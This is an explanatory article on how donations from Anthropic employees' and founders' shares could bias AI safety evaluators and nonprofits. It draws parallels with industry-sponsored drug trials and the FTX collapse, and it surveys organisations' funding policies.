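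An evaluator with a $20 million budget might get $12 million of it from Anthropic employees. Suppose it finds a serious flaw and recommends delaying a model, and Anthropic's share price falls by 10%. If the donors keep giving the same number of shares, the evaluator loses $1.2 million. If they decide it has become unreasonable and stop giving, it loses all $12 million. Losing the donors' goodwill would therefore cost it ten times as much as the fall in the share price, and it can protect that goodwill by softening a sentence or choosing a less awkward question. The experiments with auditors and agents suggest that its staff might not notice they were doing this.

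The share price matters more in a crash. If Anthropic's shares halved, the same evaluator would lose $6 million, or 30% of its budget. TNW argues that money for auditing AI would shrink just as the need for audits grew. As with hedging, whether that happens depends on why the shares fell. Coefficient Giving's older money offers only limited protection, because Dustin Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI.

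Campaigners for a pause in AI development have the most to complain about. Transformer expects PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to get little of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Legal limits are a less sinister explanation for at least part of the pattern. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Good Ventures, is a private foundation, and American law bars such foundations from funding election campaigns and sharply restricts their funding of lobbying.

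That explanation doesn't increase the campaigners' budgets, and the new money comes with similar limits. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees who have made binding pledges to give shares to charity cannot use those shares to back a candidate. Technical research can draw on almost all of the $249 billion, while a campaign to change the law depends mainly on what people give from their own money.

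### How a field can tilt without a plan

Some critics think AI wealth could distort the whole field even if nobody intends it. One wrote on an effective altruism forum in 2026 that effective altruism drew people into AI safety, some of them joined AI companies and became rich, and their money now funds the groups that oversee those companies. The critic considers the field captured once a watchdog becomes less able to publish findings that would threaten its funders, even if the funders are behaving well and the watchdog has nothing damaging to report.

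Suppose 1,000 Anthropic employees each give $1 million a year to AI safety. Of these, 800 think frontier companies should continue with better safeguards, and 200 want a halt. If they all follow their own views, $800 million goes to work that assumes the companies will continue and $200 million to work that opposes them. But if they all defer to an adviser who shares the majority's view and looks for the single best use of each dollar, the first kind of work may get the entire $1 billion, even though everyone acted in good faith. Effective altruists' habit of deferring to expert recommendations serves them well when choosing between malaria charities, but here it could leave the work the minority favors without funding.

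Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says they tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". Groups whose work suits donors can hire more people and publish more papers, and some of the people they train later become grantmakers.

One answer is that the donors are simply funding what they believe in. If a halt is a bad idea, they should not fund it. The tilt is a problem only if their jobs have shaped their beliefs more than the evidence has. That is hard to tell from outside, particularly because Anthropic tends to hire people who already share its outlook.

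The donors also disagree with one another more than the critic's argument suggests. More than a thousand frontier-company employees signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and some of Anthropic's safety researchers endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning. By March 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and its employees had given about $400,000 to such candidates' campaigns. None of this money was for a pause, but it counts against the idea that people with Anthropic shares will never fund efforts to pass rules that bind the company.

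The critic predicted that within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, that groups calling for binding limits would grow more slowly than the rest, and that METR, which restricts the money it accepts, would fall behind friendlier evaluators. The critic would admit to being wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

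The first prediction is a weak test because it is very likely to come true. If other donors keep giving $1.6 billion a year, Anthropic's shareholders need to add only about $1.1 billion to reach 40%, which is less than 0.5% of $249 billion. The second prediction is a better test, although campaigners could also grow slowly because their campaigns are failing.

### The record in drug research

Nobody has measured how donors affect AI evaluations. Medicine has decades of evidence on a similar problem, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

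The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of all independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies scored no worse on most standard measures of quality and did better on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods would usually have missed the problem.

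Some of the bias enters when researchers choose what to compare. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of company-funded trials comparing one newer antipsychotic drug with another favoured the sponsor's product, a pattern reflected in their title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. A company can get such a result without falsifying data, for example by testing its own drug at the ideal dose and its rival's at a poor one.

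Bias also enters at publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared medical journals with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and researchers published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they published three as failures, presented 11 as successes and left 22 unpublished. Doctors who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

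An AI evaluator funded by a few hundred employees is in a better position than a researcher running a drug company's trial, because the donors do not design its tests, own its data or read its drafts. The effect of the funding should therefore be weaker. An evaluator that an AI company pays directly is a closer parallel to the drug researcher. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation, and the two expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

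Missing AI tests are harder to detect than missing drug trials. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the FDA had a full record of them. Nobody holds an equivalent record for AI, so if an evaluator quietly drops an awkward test, outsiders may never find out. Evaluators could fix much of this problem by announcing in advance which tests they will run, then publishing every result.

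### Who accepts what

AI organisations have very different rules about money from the industry. The table gives their positions as Transformer reported them in March 2026.

| Organisation | Policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR (tests frontier models) | No money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with on major risk decisions | Gifts from other employees, though METR says it is much stricter in practice |
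| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | No money from frontier companies or, at present, their employees | Money that arrives through another funder |
| Epoch AI (tracks AI progress) | Accepts money from large AI companies | Whether the payment affects what it studies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published rule on gifts from frontier-company employees | Everything, unless they have private rules |

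The lack of a rule matters more at some of these organisations than at others. MIRI wants AI development to stop, so it is unlikely to attract many Anthropic donors. For an organisation that companies might ask to review their safety claims, publishing a rule takes little effort and gives readers the information they need.

Even a strict funding rule usually covers only the immediate donor. Tarbell takes nothing from frontier-company employees, but it publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The couple behind Coefficient Giving have put their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving now invites other wealthy donors to join its funds. A grant can pass through two respectable organisations and still come from AI shares. Evaluators that want independence from AI wealth would have to ask their funders where the money comes from.

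Refusing money can also harm the field. METR has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. If a less careful rival accepts them, it can hire more evaluators and take on more of the work, which would make the average AI evaluation less independent. The leading evaluators could avoid this by adopting a common rule for donations, but AI companies would have to support the rule, since they decide who gets access to their models.

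### Pools, regranters and new donors

A pooled fund separates donors from the groups they support, because many people pay in and a board decides who gets the money. If the board members own no AI shares and donors cannot withdraw their gifts, an evaluator has no particular donor to please. Coefficient Giving already runs funds of this kind for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, though donors who dislike its choices can stop adding money.

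Pools also worsen the problem of blind spots, because one board's mistakes affect every donor's giving. Coefficient Giving admits that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". It estimates that the opportunities it refers to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety itself, because they include work it is badly placed to fund.

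In independent regranting, a donor gives budgets to, say, 20 people with different views and lets each of them choose what to fund. If each has a 10% chance of funding an unusual project, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will, compared with 10% for a single board with the same taste. This helps neglected ideas get funded, but it helps harmful ones just as much, so regranters need some way to warn each other about dangerous projects. And if all 20 come from the same social circle in Berkeley, they will mostly make the same choices, and the advantage largely disappears.

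Donors from outside that circle would do more to vary the field's outlook. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that has committed $500 million to work on AI that keeps people in control of how technology develops. It plans to pool its money in a fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The sum is large compared with Redwood's grant but small compared with $249 billion, and much of it will go to concerns other than extinction. Governments could provide more without depending on anyone's shares. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University and a harsh critic of effective altruism, thinks individual watchdogs will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless there are ways to hold the whole industry to account.

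### The FTX precedent

Effective altruists have already planned around one sudden fortune. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund. Within months, it had promised more than $100 million in grants, much of it for reducing catastrophic risks. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects. FTX collapsed that November, and grants that people had counted on never arrived.

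Some charities also had to return money they had already received. FTX had been using its customers' deposits, and bankruptcy law lets creditors recover certain gifts an insolvent company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, which then housed several of the movement's main organisations, agreed to repay about $27 million.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its $500 million stake in Anthropic, roughly 8% of the company, to repay creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the proceeds at $884 million, which covers only the first and larger of two sales. An effective altruist had made one of the best investments of the decade, but none of the proceeds went to AI safety.

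Donations from Anthropic's staff are much safer than that. The company sells a real product, its employees acquired their shares lawfully, and a charity that has sold donated shares can keep the cash even if the company later fails. The Public Benefit Fund is more exposed. Anthropic owns it outright, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, creditors could probably claim whatever the fund had not yet given away. A charity that wants to avoid the mistakes of 2022 should treat the fund's plans and the founders' pledge as good intentions, and hire staff only with money it already has.

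Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Several hundred Anthropic donors are an improvement on one Bankman-Fried, since the funding would not end if one of them lost interest or went to prison. But they hold shares in the same company, so a charity with 200 of these donors may look well diversified even though all 200 could have less to give in a bad year for Anthropic.
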